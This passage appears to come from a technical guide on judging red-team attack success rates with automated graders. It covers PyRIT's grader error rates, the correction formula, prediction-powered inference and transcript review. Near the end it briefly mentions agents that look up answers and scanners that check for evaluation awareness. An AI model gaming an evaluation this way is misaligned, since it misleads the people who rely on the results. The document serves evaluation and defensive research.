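At thirty seconds a response, one person needs about eight hours to label 1,000 responses, and one person's labels may not be enough. In Microsoft's *Scorer Evaluations*, an older demonstration of PyRIT, three people rated responses for hate speech. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66. Alpha allows for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. PyRIT's documentation calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate. Alpha was 0.68 with a judge's scores included, so the judge disagreed with the people about as much as they disagreed with each other. The published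 statistics imply a sample of only 15 responses, so this result is more an illustration than a finding.

Labelling mistakes distort a score in the same way a grader's mistakes do. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers checked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. If labellers are wrong about 5% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, their labels would show a rate of 6.8% on a target with a true rate of 2%, slightly worse than the grader they are supposed to check. A majority vote of three people who make independent mistakes would lower the figure to about 2.7%, at three times the cost.

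Voting does not help when people disagree about what is harmful. Lee and colleagues, whose correction method appears below, assume that people agree or have an agreed procedure for settling disputes. When neither is true, a team can report a range, because no statistical method can determine which end is right. If labellers unanimously call 15 of 1,000 random responses harmful and split on another ten, the rate is 1.5% without the disputed responses and 2.5% with them.

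### How PyRIT and Google check a grader

PyRIT's judges could miss harmful content that came with polite disclaimers, or raise false alarms, so the developers measured how often the judges were wrong. Song's post explains the method: Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and responses. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives the results.

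For yes-or-no graders, PyRIT reports accuracy (the share of verdicts that match the human labels), precision, recall (the TPR) and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The table shows two of the ten graders in the published results, both based on GPT-4o. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| What the grader asks | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (TPR) | F1 | FPR |
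|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the target refuse? (if not, the attack succeeded) | 83.3% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 0.85 | 28% |
| Did the response meet the attack's objective? | 81.3% | 88.7% | 70.2% | 0.78 | 8% |

The refusal grader has the highest F1 of the ten, and PyRIT can automatically mark the grader with the best F1 for users to pick. But the refusal grader would be a poor choice for a well-defended target. If the true attack success rate were 2%, the rate measured with the refusal grader would be about 30%, compared with about 10% for the other grader. The refusal grader has the higher F1 because nearly half the responses in Microsoft's labelled set are successes, which leaves relatively few harmless responses for it to wrongly count as successes.

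For graders that score severity from 0 to 1, PyRIT reports Krippendorff's alpha and the mean absolute error, the average gap between the grader's score and the human score. Many of these graders use a five-point scale, so one step is worth 0.25. The same model can be a decent grader for one kind of harm and a bad one for another. On violence, a GPT-4o judge had an error of 0.16, or about two-thirds of a step, and an alpha of 0.85. On software exploits, a judge based on the same model had an error of 0.34 and an alpha of 0.49, which PyRIT's documentation classes as weak agreement.

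PyRIT stores these results under a code computed from the grader's whole configuration. A change to the model, the instructions or the temperature produces a new code, and the old results no longer apply. Users can also test their own graders on Microsoft's labelled responses. This is an easy way to reject a bad grader, but the responses do not come from the user's own product, so the error rates may be different there.

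On Google's service, customers supply the human ratings. The service returns a confusion matrix, which counts each combination of human and automated verdict, and two summary measures that Google Cloud defines. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of real failures that the grader correctly leaves unflagged, so a grader that never flags anything scores 50%, however rare successes are. "Balanced F1" is the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is. Despite its name, it hides errors on rare labels. If 2% of responses are harmful, a grader that never flags anything gets a balanced F1 of 0.97.

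Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing a judge to compare models. Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, it does not depend on how common successes are in the labelled set. It rises and falls with TPR minus FPR. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the gap between their reported scores equals the true gap multiplied by that difference. The argument is convincing for comparisons in general, but balanced accuracy weights both error rates equally. It still ranks PyRIT's refusal grader first, by 84% to 81%. The FPR alone is more informative for a target on which attacks rarely succeed.

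### The correction formula

Once a team knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate. If $r$ is the reported rate and $a$ the true one, the earlier formula gives

$$r = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a.$$

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by the difference gives

$$a = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

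With a reported rate of 6.7%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the formula gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the FPR, which the team estimates from its labels. The corrected rate is 3.1% if the FPR is really 4%, 0.8% if it is 6%, and negative if it is 7%. Lee and colleagues set negative values to zero, so a corrected rate of 0% may only mean that the team overestimated the FPR.

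Suppose people label 200 harmless responses and the grader flags ten of them. The 95% margin of error on the FPR is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{200}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}.$$

Multiplying the uncertainty in the FPR by $1-a$ (0.98) and dividing by TPR − FPR (0.85) gives an uncertainty of about ±3.5 points in the corrected rate. Since the estimate is 2%, the true rate could be anything from zero to 5.5%, and this range leaves out every other source of error.

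The margin shrinks slowly because it depends on the square root of the number of labels.

| Labelled harmless responses | Margin on the corrected rate, from the FPR alone |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±3.5 points |
| 600 | ±2.0 points |
| 2,400 | ±1.0 point |
| 9,700 | ±0.5 points |

Uncertainty about the TPR matters much less here. With only 50 labelled harmful responses, it adds about ±0.2 points, because there are few real successes to miss. Lee and colleagues derive the best way to split a labelling budget, which for this grader is about ten harmless responses for every harmful one. They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to roughly estimate the error rates.

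A team that can collect 2,400 human labels might do better to ignore the grader. If people label a random sample of responses and count the harmful ones, about 750 labels give a margin of ±1 point at a true rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, given the same number of labels and unlimited automated verdicts. By their condition, the grader in this example does so only if the true rate is between about 8% and 87%. They also tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and found that human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any of them. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did well enough to be worth using.

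*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The study had 65,704 pairs, too many for people to read, and checked the judge on 164 labelled ones. The judge correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar ones. The study corrected its rates and included the uncertainty about both error rates in its margins, which is good practice. But three false alarms in 94 are compatible with an FPR from below 1% to 9%, and the study states that its correction assumes the same error rates across all the pairs.

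### Combining human labels with automated grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the automated verdicts without estimating the TPR or FPR. People label a random sample of the responses, and the grader grades all of them. The team then measures how much the grader's rate exceeds the human rate on the labelled sample and subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the rest.

Say the grader flags 6.7% of the unlabelled responses. In a labelled sample of 1,000, it flags 72 and people find 22 harmful, so it overstates the rate by 5 points. The estimate is 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%. In symbols, if $h$ is the share of the labelled sample that people call harmful, $r_L$ the share of it that the grader flags, and $r$ the share flagged among the other responses, then

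$$\hat a = h + \lambda\,(r - r_L),$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The human count here is 2.2%. PPI lowers it because the labelled sample happened to contain more flagged responses than usual, which suggests that it also contained more harmful ones.

Most of this grader's flags are false alarms, however, so an unusual number of flags is only weak evidence about the number of harmful responses. A tuned version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the grader. In this example the best value is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 2.1%.

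*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas, and the one from Lee and colleagues, to 1,000 randomly chosen responses with labels and 10,000 others scored only by the grader.

| Method | Margin at a true rate of 2% | Margin at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points | ±2.8 points |
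| Correction formula | ±1.7 points | ±2.1 points |
| PPI | ±1.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| Tuned PPI | ±0.8 points | ±1.7 points |

At 30%, using the grader's verdicts with tuned PPI cuts the margin of error by about 40%. At 2%, the grader barely helps, and both simpler methods do worse than discarding its verdicts.

At low rates, the choice of responses to label makes more difference. If people label 400 flagged and 600 unflagged responses, as in the sample described earlier, the team can multiply the harmful share of each group by the group's size and add the results:

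$$6.7\% \times 0.27 + 93.3\% \times 0.002 \approx 2.0\%.$$

The margin is then about ±0.5 points for the same 1,000 labels. This figure is rough because it depends on finding one or two missed successes among 600 responses, and more than a quarter of the time people would find none.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Claude Opus 4's answers against those of three other models, with 400 to 500 comparisons for each pair of models and human labels for a tenth of them. The judges' raw win rates were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. The correction formula's intervals always did, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless. Tuned PPI's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as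 they should. This is much better than the formula, but by a standard calculation the 45 or so human labels alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so the judges, which were weak, apparently added nothing.

Newer methods try to get more accurate estimates from very few labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the grader's error rates together, and keep each error rate within a range that is plausible given the labels. This introduces a small bias but prevents extreme estimates. A version that first groups responses by the grader's confidence had up to about 30% lower squared error than the best alternative, or about 16% lower typical error. The gains were often smaller than this, and were largest when labels were scarcest.

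### Reusing error rates

Labelling a new sample for every target is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler shows how badly this can go. On the biology questions described earlier, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
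|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the comparison much worse than no correction. Separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Tuned PPI ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap between them threefold. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and a correction formula can't recover information missing from the verdicts.

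Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models does not fully protect against a wrong correction either. On the mathematics questions, the difference in the judge's performance on the two models was not statistically significant. Yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

Lee and colleagues fairly point out that the correction formula still works when the true rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI needs labels from the target it is estimating. Suppose a team labels responses from an old version of a product, where the true rate is 10% and the grader reports 13.5%. In the new version, the true rate is 2% and the grader reports 6.7%. PPI would subtract the old overstatement of 3.5 points and estimate 3.2%, while the correction formula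 would still return 2%. But Fiedler's results give little reason to expect stable error rates, so new labels for each target are the safer choice when a team can get them. Fiedler also recommends stating how many labels a corrected score rests on and whether they came from the same model, and making a weaker claim when the judge turns out to be poor.

### Remedies that need fewer labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of flags are real and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one real success is 20% with one flag and 67% with five, and it reaches 95% with 14. Collecting more flags makes the attack longer and requires more calls to the target and the grader. The method works only if the target sometimes complies. If it never does, and the grader has a false positive rate of 1%,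 392 tries produce about four false alarms per goal, and a rule that required three flags would still count about 75% of the goals as met. A stricter rule would also miss goals on which the attack really worked only once, so somebody still has to read the flagged responses.

The garak experiment showed that a team can replace graders only where they fail, using few human labels. Erez and colleagues kept the number of labels low by looking for failures only where two graders disagreed and using a third model as the reference. But this method can't detect a category in which both graders make the same mistakes. Scores from a new grader also can't be compared with those from earlier scans, as happens when the default judge changes.

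A team can also keep both graders and report both scores, though this requires a second set of verdicts. According to UK AISI, Inspect can use several graders in one run. Reporting both scores would have helped in a case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from a 2024 study, where two graders disagreed about which model was safer. A rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. A reader who saw only one pair of scores would not have known about the disagreement.

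The true rate can lie outside the range between two graders' scores, however, so that range shouldn't be treated as a confidence interval. For a target with a true rate of 2%, PyRIT's two graders would report about 30% and 10%. The graders' disagreements are more useful than their scores. If two graders give different verdicts on 10% of responses, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. Those responses are also a good place to start human review.

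For graders that run software tests, the equivalent of a labelled sample is a set of solutions whose quality the team already knows, such as the reference solutions and empty patches mentioned earlier. Running them takes some computing time but no human labour. This check can still miss tests that are too strict or too lenient, and finding those requires an engineer to read the task and the tests together.

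Reading transcripts is the slowest remedy. If an agent's transcript takes 20 minutes to read, 500 of them take one person about a month of full-time work. But reading them can reveal problems that an error rate cannot explain, such as a broken link to the data or an agent that looked up the answer. UK AISI's documentation describes scanners for Inspect that search transcripts for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness and faulty test environments. Scanners reduce the reading but can miss problems, so a team should also read some of the transcripts they don't flag, including some in which the agent passed.
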